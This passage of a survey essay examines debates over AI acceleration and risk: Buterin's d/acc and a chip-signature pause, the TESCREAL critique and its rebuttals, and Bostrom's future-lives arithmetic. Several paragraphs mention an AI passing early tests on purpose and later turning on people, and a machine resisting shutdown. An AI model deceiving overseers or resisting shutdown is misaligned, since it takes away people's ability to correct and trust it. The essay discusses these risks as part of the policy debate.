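Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, answered Andreessen in November 2023 with an essay called "My techno-optimism". He agreed that technology had been overwhelmingly good for people and that delaying it usually does harm. He made an exception for AI, because a new kind of mind might overtake humans and displace them. He also thought that the direction of progress matters as much as its speed, and that markets will not always lead in a good direction. He called his alternative d/acc, where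 the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential.

Buterin asks whether a technology makes it easier to attack people or to protect them. His examples of protection cover several fields:

- Against disease, cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and quickly made vaccines.
- Against disasters and war, power and communications that keep working when part of a network fails.
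- Against hackers, software whose correctness a computer can prove, and cryptography that lets people show they are over 18, for example, without revealing who they are.
- Against deception, tools such as Community Notes on the social network X, which displays a correction only when users who normally disagree both find it helpful.

Buterin values decentralisation because, when attacking is easy, people either live in fear of each other or submit to someone strong enough to protect everybody, who may then turn on them. When defence is easy, small groups can protect themselves. He gives the example of Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay free. He fears that a project to build safe superintelligence under one company or one world body would create that kind of protector. In nine versions of a Twitter poll, he asked his followers whether they would prefer a single group to monopolise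 advanced AI or the world to wait ten years for it. The majority chose to wait every time. His followers don't represent the general public, but many are technology enthusiasts, who might be expected to be impatient.

The idea descends from differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in his 2002 paper on existential risks. It calls for slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. Bostrom was answering a familiar objection to bans, that somebody will eventually build whatever can be built. In *Superintelligence* he replies that even if this is true, the order in which technologies arrive can still matter. A vaccine, for example, is worth much more if it arrives before the engineered virus.

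Buterin acknowledges the debt and calls d/acc a rebranding of the idea with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. The two ideas differ more than this description suggests. In 2019 Bostrom considered a system of worldwide surveillance that could catch anyone about to use a devastating weapon. Such a system would be defensive and might reduce existential risk, so it could pass Bostrom's test, but it would fail Buterin's because whoever ran it would have power over everybody else.

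AI is the hardest case for either test. The same model can find a software flaw for the owner to repair or for a thief to exploit. Filtered air and better passwords also seem modest protection against an AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. Buterin hopes people will eventually keep up by merging with machines through brain-computer interfaces, but that would take decades, and he isn't sure we have that long.

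Buterin addressed this problem in a January 2025 follow-up, "d/acc: one year later". If AGI was three years away and superintelligence another three, he wrote, speeding up the good technologies would not be enough, and governments would also have to slow down the bad ones. Like More, he would start with liability. He would apply it to users and deployers of AI as well as developers. If that proved too weak, he would accept a "soft pause", in which governments could respond to an emergency by cutting the computing power available worldwide by 90 to 99% for one or two years, to give people time to prepare.

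To make this possible, manufacturers would put a special component in every industrial-scale AI chip, but not in ordinary laptops. The chip would keep running only if it received signatures each week from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so the bodies could not shut down only their enemies' machines.

Buterin's proposal is the most detailed mechanism for a pause put forward in this dispute. Its weakness is that factories would have to install the component years before an emergency, and chips already sold would lack it. Better algorithms also need less hardware over time, so a 99% cut in computing power would cause a shorter delay each year. Although Buterin distrusts central power, any one of the three signing bodies could shut down most of the world's AI by withholding its signature. He would presumably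 say that the power to stop everyone equally is less dangerous than the power to choose whom to stop. In January 2026 he set aside 16,384 ether, then worth about $45 million, for open-source software and hardware that users can check for themselves.

### What each would do with six months

If the laboratories had agreed in March 2023 to halt training for six months, Wood's reasoning would have favoured the pause, provided that people used the time to study how AI could fail disastrously and what regulators should do about it. A techno-progressive would have added that elected governments should have a say in when training resumed. Wood and the techno-progressive would both have to explain why six months would be enough, since writing and passing a single law usually takes longer.

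Marc Andreessen would reject a six-month pause whatever it produced, because he counts the deaths that delay would cause and considers the danger imaginary. Max More and Ben Goertzel would also reject it, but their objections depend on facts. More would lose two of his main objections if developers in every country could verify the pause and it slowed no medical research. Goertzel would lose his if language models turned out to be a route to AGI.

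Buterin's position implies that 2023 was probably too early for a pause. He wants to save it for a critical moment, when a year of intense effort could be worth far more than a year of complacency. Nobody had the means to enforce a pause in 2023 either. But his plan requires somebody to recognise the critical moment, and Yudkowsky's complaint about the original letter was that a laboratory could pass that moment without knowing.

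## The TESCREAL critique and the left-futurist reply

Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru think the people who want AI to arrive sooner and the people who fear it belong to the same movement. Torres is a philosopher and historian who writes about human extinction. Gebru is a computer scientist known for her work on algorithmic bias and the founder of DAIR, a research institute meant to counter the influence of large technology companies. In "The TESCREAL Bundle: Eugenics and the Promise of Utopia through Artificial General Intelligence" (*First Monday*, April 2024), they argue that the goal of building AGI, which many people in AI treat as needing no defence, comes from a set of ideologies that grew out of twentieth-century eugenics.

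TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means the community around Yudkowsky whose members try to reason better. Cosmism, in Goertzel's modern version, is the hope that minds will spread through space and re-engineer the universe. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

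The acronym TESCREAL began as shorthand. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation with Gebru, Torres recalls that the draft had become unmanageable because whenever they named Bostrom, they had to explain that he was a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, expected the singularity, knew Goertzel well, had close ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and helped to found longtermism.

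Gebru and Torres make four claims that need different kinds of evidence, and a reader could accept any one of them and reject the others. They say that the TESCREAL movements share people and origins, that these movements descend from eugenics, that the same hopes drive both the promises and the warnings about AGI, and that the pursuit of AGI harms people now.

### One network with seven names

Bostrom and Yudkowsky are the best evidence that the movements shared people, since nearly all seven labels fit both of them. Institutions also overlapped. Torres says that Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute shared office space for many years with the Centre for Effective Altruism, the main effective altruist organisation.

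Part of the overlap follows from how the ideologies are defined. Torres describes Extropianism as the first organised transhumanist movement, singularitarianism as transhumanism with more emphasis on the singularity, and cosmism as "transhumanism on steroids". If all three are kinds of transhumanism, we should expect the same people to have believed in them. The links to rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism are more informative, because a person can want to think clearly or give money well without wanting to become posthuman. Gebru grants that these three don't have to be transhumanist, although she finds the same urge to maximise some total in all seven ideologies.

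The evidence for those links concerns founders, offices and donors. It establishes that leading figures formed a network, but not how many ordinary effective altruists want to upload their minds. The paper's claim is narrower than the acronym sometimes suggests in online arguments. According to a digest by Globaia, the paper is about the ideologies behind the race to AGI, and it acknowledges that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to those ideologies.

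### The eugenics charge

Torres distinguishes two waves of eugenics by their methods. First-wave eugenicists wanted to change the population over generations by having people with supposedly desirable traits have more children and other people have fewer. The second wave formed from the 1970s around the possibility of altering individuals directly through genetic engineering. Transhumanism connects the two waves. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society soon afterwards, and Torres argues that the early transhumanists extended the eugenic ambition from perfecting humanity to surpassing it.

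This part of the history is solid. Its implications depend on how much weight one gives to coercion, since governments in the first wave sterilised people by force. Transhumanists want individuals and parents to choose enhancements for themselves, which philosophers call "liberal eugenics". Torres doubts that it would stay liberal in practice. If most parents in a city chose embryos for high test scores and the schools adjusted to the new average, a couple who refused would have broken no law, but their child would struggle. Techno-progressives share this worry, and want both public access to enhancement and protection for those who decline it.

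The stronger evidence is what particular people have written. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks includes a short entry on "dysgenic" pressures, the old eugenic fear that less intelligent people will have more children, but he says evolution is too slow for this to matter before other technologies overtake it. In January 2023 he apologised for a 1990s email to the Extropians list in which he claimed that Black people are less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Torres reports that several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book that tied intelligence to race and class. Torres also points to the philosopher Peter Singer, an inspiration to effective altruists, who defended infanticide for some disabled babies in a 1980s book.

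Torres collected these cases as the "more egregious and shocking" ones, so they show that the movements had this problem but not how common the attitudes are. Some of the evidence also counts against the charge. Bostrom discusses selective breeding in one paragraph of *Superintelligence*, where he says that a large eugenics programme would face "major political and moral hurdles" and take many generations. He then turns to faster methods, including genetic selection. The chapter lists ways superintelligence might come about, and he is not recommending all of them.

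*The Bell Curve* is also connected to AI research through a widely read 2023 paper in which Microsoft researchers found "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. The researchers took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 newspaper editorial by 52 academics defending the science behind Murray's book. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper about anti-Blackness in AI safety, follows Gebru and Torres in tying the bundle to eugenic ideas about IQ. It also draws on the theorist Sylvia Wynter to argue that the "humanity" transhumanists hope to liberate has never really included Black people.

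A company that borrows a definition from that literature should explain why. But Bostrom's argument that superintelligence is dangerous depends only on a machine's ability to predict and plan. A machine that could outmanoeuvre every government would be dangerous whether or not IQ tests measure anything worthwhile in people.

### The same hopes behind promises and warnings

In the Truthdig conversation, Torres says accelerationists and "doomers" imagine the same future, in which people become digital, live forever and colonise space. They differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. Torres's Truthdig essay *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* traces both camps to common origins. Yudkowsky's career is good evidence for this, since he planned to bring about the singularity before he began to fear it.

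Gebru and Torres also argue that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI. They have unexpected support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, because he had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind find funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Former OpenAI staff who worried about safety later founded Anthropic, which Gebru says received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists. Each of these companies could say that powerful AI was coming anyway and that careful people should build it first, so on this reading fear of catastrophe has been a reason to join the race.

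That describes some laboratories well but Yudkowsky poorly, since he wants everyone to stop. Altman was talking about the effect Yudkowsky had, which is very different from what Yudkowsky wanted. It is also unclear how much the ideology adds to ordinary motives. Google and Facebook had commercial reasons to open AI laboratories, and governments have military ones. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, also names AGI as its goal. Perhaps he picked that up from OpenAI, in which case the influence spread a long way. Or perhaps any company with enough chips would eventually aim for the most general product it could sell. A historian could investigate this by comparing what laboratories built, and how fast, depending on whether their founders came from these circles.

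Gebru and Torres also make an argument about safety testing that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. In the paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society republished, they argue that engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application by standard methods but can't properly test an undefined system like "AGI" for safety. An engineer testing a bridge needs to know what load it should carry, and nobody can write an equivalent specification for a machine that is supposed to do everything.

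Bostrom also thinks that testing will fail, but because of the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to turn against people. Gebru and Torres think it will fail because AGI has no specification to test against, whether or not the AI is scheming. Their argument would also apply to a harmless but unreliable system, which makes it more useful than Bostrom's for regulating products already on sale. It also gives them a reason to reject "safe AGI" as a research goal. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one. Yudkowsky also supports a moratorium, though he would disagree with Gebru and Torres about almost everything else.

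The claim about present harm concerns where money, staff and attention go. According to TIME, Gebru's institute, DAIR, studies both the ideologies of AGI and the industry's dependence on poorly paid workers, many of them in the Global South. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page that introduces the paper, DAIR mocks the "measly price" of seven trillion dollars that it says Altman put on the project. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), which maps the quarrel between AI ethics and alignment researchers, records a sharp version of the elitism charge, that rich people worry about extinction because it is the only harm from AI that would reach them as soon as it reached everyone else. The present harms are real whatever ideology lies behind them, and people could object to them just as strongly without ever having heard of eugenics.

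### Bostrom's 10⁵² lives

Torres's main argument that the bundle is dangerous concerns an estimate in Bostrom's 2013 paper "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" of how many people could ever live if humanity survived. For Earth alone, Bostrom supposes a population of a billion for a billion years, which gives 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. If civilisation spread through space and ran minds on computers, he thinks the number could reach at least 10⁵².

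Bostrom then makes two concessions to the sceptic. He gives the larger estimate only a 1% chance of being correct, and he imagines an action that reduces existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. The sum runs as follows:

- expected future lives: 10⁵² × 10⁻² = 10⁵⁰
- reduction in risk: 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻² = 10⁻²⁰
- expected lives gained: 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰

Bostrom's stated answer is "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 10²⁰ lives. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum asked about the mismatch in *Help me understand this expected value calculation*, where another reader checked the multiplication and also got 10³⁰, which is correct. On Bostrom's own assumptions, the action is worth 10²¹ times as much as a billion lives, so his figure is ten billion times too small.

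He gets the more modest version right. With only the 10¹⁶ lives on Earth, reducing the risk by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is worth a hundred million (10⁸) lives.

Correcting the mistake makes the conclusion more extreme, so the mistake doesn't help Torres's case. Torres illustrates the problem with two buttons, one that saves a billion living people from electrocution and one that reduces the probability of an existential catastrophe by an almost negligible amount. You should press the second button, by Bostrom's calculation, as long as it reduces the risk by more than 10⁻⁴¹, because 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻⁴¹ is a billion.

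Critics' objections to this reasoning would stand even if the figure were corrected. Some hold a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. On that view, nobody suffers from never being born, so the 10⁵² lives don't count and the billion people facing electrocution clearly take priority. The calculation works only on an impersonal view, which also counts people who might exist in the future.

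Other critics object to the probabilities, because nobody can measure a change of 10⁻²⁰ in the risk of extinction, or even tell whether it is a reduction. A grant for AI safety might have one chance in 10²⁰ of preventing a disaster and the same chance of causing one, for instance by drawing a careless company into the field. The two effects would then cancel, and we could not find evidence to rule this out.

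The large number also makes evidence nearly irrelevant. If Bostrom had given his estimate of future lives one chance in a billion of being right, instead of one in a hundred, the action would still be worth 10²³ lives. We should be suspicious of a method whose conclusion stays the same under almost any change in its assumptions.

Torres worries most about what people would feel permitted to do for the sake of a utopian future. If paradise for trillions is at stake, Torres asks, "what exactly is off the table" for protecting it? A government that accepted this reasoning could justify nearly any cruelty by claiming that it made that paradise even slightly more likely.

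Bostrom himself raised the problem of tiny probabilities in "Pascal's Mugging", a short dialogue from 2009. An unarmed mugger persuades a philosopher to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward the next day. The philosopher thinks the promise is almost certainly false, but the mugger raises the reward until the expected value favors handing over the wallet.

The case for taking AI risk seriously also doesn't depend on counting future lives. If AI has a 1% chance of killing the eight billion people now alive, the expected loss is 80 million existing people. One can dispute the 1%, as Goertzel would, but the argument holds even on the person-affecting view. The estimate of 10⁵² future lives matters when the probability is minute, or when someone proposes to sacrifice many people today to slightly improve the odds for future people.

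### Hughes and Sennesh on the politics of the label

James Hughes of the IEET and Eli Sennesh, later a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, replied early, in the 2023 essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL." Gebru and Torres had by then presented the idea in articles and talks but not yet in *First Monday*. Hughes and Sennesh share some of the pair's criticisms of the philosophies and their dislike of Silicon Valley's elites. They object to treating companies, universities and charities as parts of one toxic project, and to using that account to link everyone who holds the ideas to racism and the political right.

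They call this a conspiracy theory, which seems too strong. A conspiracy theory alleges secret coordination, while Gebru and Torres rely on published books, public donations and shared offices. Pointing out that the same man founded the World Transhumanist Association and the Future of Humanity Institute isn't a conspiracy theory.

The conspiracy charge is stronger against the way the theory handles disagreement. Andreessen's call to speed up AI and Yudkowsky's call to stop it both count as evidence of TESCREAL, so Gebru and Torres have to say what a transhumanist could do that would count against the theory. This demand for a risky prediction is the useful part of the charge, and they could meet it by naming a policy that someone in the bundle would never support.

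Hughes and Sennesh also say that each philosophy has a progressive wing which the label hides. The history supports them: Haldane and Bernal were socialists, and Hughes's surveys found many left-wing members. Who someone worked with is also very little guide to what they want a government to do. Hughes himself is the hardest case for the TESCREAL label, because he co-founded the IEET with Bostrom and belongs to the network by any reasonable test, yet he is a social democrat.

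Gebru and Torres could answer that transhumanism's left wing has lost. By Hughes's own account, it lost the board of the World Transhumanist Association, and the people who now finance large AI companies didn't get their ideas from the Technoprogressive Declaration. This is a fair point about power, and it is roughly why Hughes and Sennesh want a "Left futurism". They say wholesale condemnation has made it harder to think about the future at all, just when people need to think about new technologies. If the left treats life extension and machine intelligence as tainted subjects, only billionaires will have plans for them.

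That gives the left a reason to avoid the label, but it doesn't show that the label is false. The label also may not have the effect the paper describes, since some people may become interested in the politics of AI because Torres made it sound alarming. After the paper appeared, Hughes and Sennesh continued the argument on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?* (2025), where they discussed what is wrong with the acronym and what an alternative to "bourgeois futurism" would look like.

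Hughes has less right than most to object when critics trace the movement's ideas to their origins. Torres calls the TESCREAL bundle a secular religion with a heaven of its own making, and Hughes had said something similar about the Singularitarians, though he did so to correct a movement he belonged to.

### Brennan's objections

Ozy Brennan, in the *Asterisk* magazine essay *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants more to the critics than Hughes and Sennesh do. Andreessen and Yudkowsky disagree fiercely about AI, but they share several premises: human minds aren't unique, the future will soon become very strange, AI will strongly shape it, and intelligence descended from ours should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant listening to both parties would notice that they agree on voting, free speech and equal laws, and would want a name for what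 they had in common. TESCREAL can be that name for outsiders who come across an argument between transhumanists.

Brennan objects that Torres then treats the premises of the conversation as the beliefs of everyone in it. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism or Extropianism, and many people who build AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies.

A second complaint is that Torres mistakes thought experiments for plans. Yudkowsky once asked whether it would be worse to torture one person for fifty years or to put a speck of dust in the eyes of an unimaginably large number of people, and he judged the torture the lesser evil. Torres finds this chilling. Brennan replies that analytic philosophers often use repugnant cases to find where their principles and intuitions conflict, and that nobody could put dust in that many eyes. Effective altruists talk of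 "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument past the point where it recommends something monstrous. Brennan admits that they have trouble explaining why they stop at one point rather than another.

This is a reasonable defence of the people but a weaker defence of their method. If people must use good sense to overrule the calculations whenever they would justify something terrible, then acting morally depends mostly on that good sense, and it is unclear how reliable it would be in someone with a large fortune or an army. Sam Bankman-Fried was an effective altruist who committed an enormous fraud. Brennan correctly notes that the movement universally condemned him and that every large movement contains people who do evil. That leaves open whether the habit of multiplying large numbers by small probabilities helped Bankman-Fried justify the fraud to himself.

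Brennan says that hardly anyone worried about AI reasons from a one-in-a-billion chance, and that most expect powerful AI within decades and think the danger considerable. But Gebru recalls that more than ten years before the Truthdig event, someone back from an effective altruism conference told her that even a minuscule chance of a hostile superintelligence made AI the most important thing to work on, because of all the people who might live later. Arguing from tiny probabilities was probably easier when almost nobody in the field believed in larger ones.

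Brennan then argues that the dispute is mostly about facts. The philosopher Toby Ord, a leading longtermist, puts the chance that climate change causes human extinction at one in a thousand. Brennan says that a longtermist who took only this risk into account should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Longtermists don't campaign for one because they think other risks are greater, and Ord puts the risk from AI over the next century at one in ten. Torres would also change priorities if convinced of that number.

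Brennan concludes that the philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". This is right when choosing between two extinction threats but wrong when choosing between an extinction threat and malaria, because that choice depends heavily on how many unborn people you count. Brennan answers this on practical grounds, saying that large funders spread their money over both and that most of what helps people now also helps their descendants.

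The essay is harshest on Torres's own remedy, which is for people "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation" and to end economic growth. Brennan writes that for most of history half of all children died before fifteen, while today 96% survive. Premature babies and people on ventilators depend on the control of nature that Torres wants to give up. Brennan also can't see how Torres would enforce a halt to AI without the threat of force that Torres condemns in Yudkowsky.

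These are serious objections to Torres's politics, but they don't address the paper's four claims. They apply even less to Gebru, who calls herself a technologist and says that the people in the bundle are keeping her from her job of building things. Brennan acknowledges that the essay deals mostly with Torres, who has written far more on the subject. Whether Gebru is right about testing doesn't depend on whether Torres's ideal society is attractive.

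### Gleiberman on effective altruism's public face

Gleiberman's working paper on effective altruism examines the same network by distinguishing the public face that newcomers saw for years, malaria nets and careful giving, from the movement's core, where members were already discussing AI and the existential risks that Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote about. On this account, longtermism was present early on, and effective altruism made transhumanist ideas respectable by presenting them as a safety problem. People who would have laughed at a plan to become posthuman were willing to fund research on preventing extinction.

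The thesis combines a claim about effects with a claim about intentions. To confirm the effect, a researcher would have to follow people over time to see whether those who join for AI safety become more favourable to radical enhancement than similar people who never joined. Brennan's remark that many effective altruists accept the case for AI safety but not for radical enhancement counts a little against this effect, though it is only one observer's impression. A weaker effect is easier to believe. Universities and foundations that once ignored the prospect of superintelligence now pay people to study it, and effective altruist money had a lot to do with that.

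Intention is harder to establish. Torres has pointed to advice that movement leaders gave on dealing with journalists and not putting people off. Brennan answers that every social movement gives such advice, and that sincere campaigners have as much reason as insincere ones to avoid sounding strange. Private letters would be better evidence. If the leaders expressed more fear in them than in public, their talk of safety was not a disguise. It would also help to look at cases where people had to choose between safety and advancing the technology. Yudkowsky chose safety and called for a halt, which someone seeking a respectable way to promote superintelligence would be unlikely to do. Donors who funded safety work and ended up owning shares in an AI company are a more ambiguous case.

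### What a bad ancestry can show

Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. He also developed the statistical ideas of correlation and regression, partly to study inherited talent, and his follower Karl Pearson extended them. Researchers now use these ideas to measure whether algorithms discriminate against Black people. They are right to do so, because the mathematics is valid regardless of Galton's motives.

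The origins of a prediction about AI also don't determine whether it is true. Julian Huxley's presidency of a eugenics society has no bearing on whether a capable machine would resist being switched off. If a suspicious origin could refute a theory, it would also refute the critics' own. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the genealogical method to the critics and traces their language about millenarianism to theological debates of the early and middle twentieth century.

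An idea's ancestry matters more when the idea is a value judgement. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom counts permanently losing the chance to become posthuman as an existential catastrophe, even if human life continues. No experiment could confirm this judgement, because it depends on what one thinks a good future contains and who gets to decide. Eugenicists gave terrible answers to both questions. Someone who learns where the posthuman ideal came from has a reason to re-examine it and to ask disabled people, for example, whether they would call such a world a failure. That person might conclude that extinction would be a disaster but staying human would not.

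An idea's effects are also separate from its truth. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the letter helped start the American project that built one. The physics in it was correct. If Altman is right about Yudkowsky, warnings about AGI similarly drew in people who then tried to build it. That would be a good reason to be careful about how one warns people, but it wouldn't make the warnings false.

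### Torres as Philippe Verdoux

Torres once worked within the movements that the acronym describes. In December 2009 the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which the IEET publishes, printed "Transhumanism, Progress and the Future" by Philippe Verdoux. Torres's CV lists an article with that title, in the same volume and issue, so Verdoux was Torres, although the CV doesn't mention the pen name. Hughes found the article's argument too bleak to inspire anybody.

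Torres stayed for another decade. The CV lists a 2017 textbook on existential risks, with a foreword by the astronomer Martin Rees, and a few days that July as a visiting researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. In 2018 Torres argued in a chapter for prioritising the control of superintelligence, and wrote a paper on the long-term future of civilisation with thirteen others, including Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg from the Extropians list. As late as 2019 Torres gave a talk in Cambridge on why human survival should be a global priority. Torres published "Against Longtermism" in 2021.

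Torres says that they used to be a longtermist and were slow to notice how widespread discriminatory attitudes were in the community. Their history makes them well informed about who knew whom. It may also have encouraged Torres to treat the TESCREAL ideologies as one movement, though many others knew only some of them.

The pessimism was there from the start. Torres later kept Verdoux's forecast of self-destruction and reversed the advice against giving technology up.

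## AlgorithmWatch and the case for putting present accountability first

Critics can reject superintelligence as a guide to policy without accepting Gebru and Torres's history of the idea. AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated systems, published such an argument in September 2025, titled *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. In it, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that powerful AI carries long-term as well as immediate risks. They object to governments organising policy around AGI and superintelligence, because highly capable models already need governing.

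Hughes would agree with much of AlgorithmWatch's politics, which puts democratic institutions and rights ahead of companies. The IEET counts AGI among the projects that deserve public money, but AlgorithmWatch wants people to decide first whether they want AGI.

### Destiny, numbers and neutrality

Loi and colleagues object above all to technological determinism. They argue that assuming AGI will arrive limits every other choice. Governments then ask how to align a superintelligence instead of asking what kinds of AI people want, who should build them and under what constraints. The paper quotes Sam Altman, who said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse, who wrote that the trends behind AI progress would have to "grind to a halt" for business to go on as usual.

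The charge of determinism fits Altman well. It fits MacAskill and Moorhouse less well, because their forecast depends on the continuation of trends that a government could interrupt. It fits Yudkowsky worst, although the paper's notes cite his 2023 TIME article as determinism in a pessimistic tone. He wrote the article to demand that governments shut down AI development, which would make no sense if nobody could prevent superintelligence.

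The three also distrust longtermist arithmetic. When researchers ask AI scientists for the probability of human-level AI by 2030, they collect personal judgements about something that has never happened, which can't be checked by repeated trials as the odds of a coin can. Longtermists then multiply such a guess by an enormous number of future people, as Bostrom did with his 10⁵² lives, and the result outweighs any present harm. The complaint is fair, but it has less force against a case that counts only people now alive. That case also relies on a guessed probability, but so does a decision to ignore the danger, which assumes the probability is near zero.

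Loi and colleagues make a more original point about long causal chains: human rights violations could erode democracy, weakened democracies could fail to cooperate, and humanity might then be unable to deal with an existential threat. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI. They suspect that longtermists neglect it because short routes are easier to model, though they admit that this needs empirical research. If they are right, longtermists should apply their own method better, since Bostrom's definition of existential risk already covers a permanent tyranny.

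Almost everyone agrees that extinction is bad, but Loi and colleagues argue that a policy against it looks neutral only because the calculation behind it leaves out whatever is hard to count. Dignity and justice can't be multiplied like numbers. On a rights-based view, a benefit elsewhere can't cancel the violation of someone's basic rights, so a welfare office that refuses people money because of a biased program wrongs them, whatever the odds of a catastrophe in 2040.

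But killing people also violates their rights, so this view gives governments a reason to guard against extinction too. And a regulator with twenty inspectors can't use it to decide how many to send to the welfare office and how many to the AI laboratories.

### Who gains from the fear of extinction

The paper also argues that the focus on extinction suits AI companies. If AI stays controllable, they keep making profits, and if it causes extinction, lost profits won't matter. A company can therefore fund safety research and look responsible without changing its business. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. In 2022 its fellowship programme placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

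The argument about profits holds for alignment research but not for a halt, because the pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have stopped the leading companies from training their next products. The fellowship gave the funder access, but showing influence would require finding a provision that Heinrich supported because of the fellowship. The $336 million reduced funding for work on present harms only if some of it would otherwise have gone to that work.

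### AlgorithmWatch's programme

AlgorithmWatch wants policy to be based on rights and evidence and to involve the people affected. It is developing tools for fundamental rights impact assessments, which compare the risks a system poses to people's rights, draw on a range of views and state the limits of the method. It studied chatbots' safeguards against misinformation during regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland, and found that they did not effectively recognise and protect regional candidates. It also investigates data centres, discrimination by algorithms and the conditions of workers who train AI.

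Work on present harms can identify a harm, the people who suffered it and the company responsible, which no forecast about superintelligence can do. It is much vaguer about future systems. Loi and colleagues want "robust guardrails for the uncertain future" and institutions that can cope with unforeseen developments, but they don't describe a guardrail or say when a regulator should stop a laboratory from training a model.

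### AI as normal technology

AlgorithmWatch takes no position on how quickly AI will change society, but in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the change to take decades. A laboratory may invent a better method quickly, but companies then have to build products from it, and people have to change how they work. Electricity did little to raise measured productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because the gains came only when owners redesigned their factories. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use took up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

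Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic built a sepsis prediction tool that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think ordinary institutions can govern AI. They would limit the power AI systems acquire instead of trusting powerful systems to have good values. An operator can give a program access only to what its task requires, monitor it, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically. They answer the paperclip story by arguing that if a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tries to steal them, its owner will shut it down long before anyone gives it more responsibility.

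That is a good answer to the worry about a literal-minded machine, but Bostrom's treacherous turn concerns a machine that passes the early tests on purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and say that defenders can examine a system's internals and use other AIs to catch it lying. They acknowledge that how much this helps depends on the system's design and on how much people invest in understanding how it works.

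Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, including that policymakers can treat speculative risks as a separate, lower-priority category. The asteroid example supports that objection, since astronomers responded to the 2% estimate by observing it more closely. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a main goal, so the two sides are closer on this point than their titles suggest.

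They are further apart on nonproliferation, meaning rules that keep powerful AI in few hands. Narayanan and Kapoor reject these rules because the rules concentrate power. They prefer resilience, the ability of hospitals, power grids and other systems to withstand an attack regardless of who launches it. But they admit that the two defences conflict, because spreading open-source AI would help if AI is a normal technology but could release something uncontrollable if it isn't.

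Their later essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, adds the practical argument that restrictions would gain defenders a few months at most, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. They concede that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything.

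Their case against drastic intervention is also not an argument against AlgorithmWatch's programme. Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, points out that the case does not extend to laws on harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

### Grba's attack on speculation

In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the Belgrade artist and researcher Dejan Grba (2025) calls speculative AI "utterly frivolous but not harmless". He argues that researchers have no precise, comprehensive definition of intelligence, and that nobody can check forecasts of superintelligence against past cases because it would be a unique event. He concludes that such forecasts have no legitimate place in policy.

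This kind of ignorance weakens reassuring forecasts as much as alarming ones. Grba also misreads Bostrom. Grba sees no reason why software with a fixed goal would define domination for itself and make it the ultimate purpose, but in Bostrom's example the machine would seek control only as a means of making more paperclips.

Grba's criticism of the companies is stronger. Large laboratories warn that AGI could be catastrophic and then suggest that only firms with strong internal controls, such as themselves, should have a licence to build it. Grba, a critic of capitalism, is making the same point here that Andreessen makes about bootleggers. Grba adds that when engineers describe their own product as dangerous, the public should first question their ethics and their employers' motives, an argument that people who fear extinction could also make.

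### Whether one fear crowds out the other

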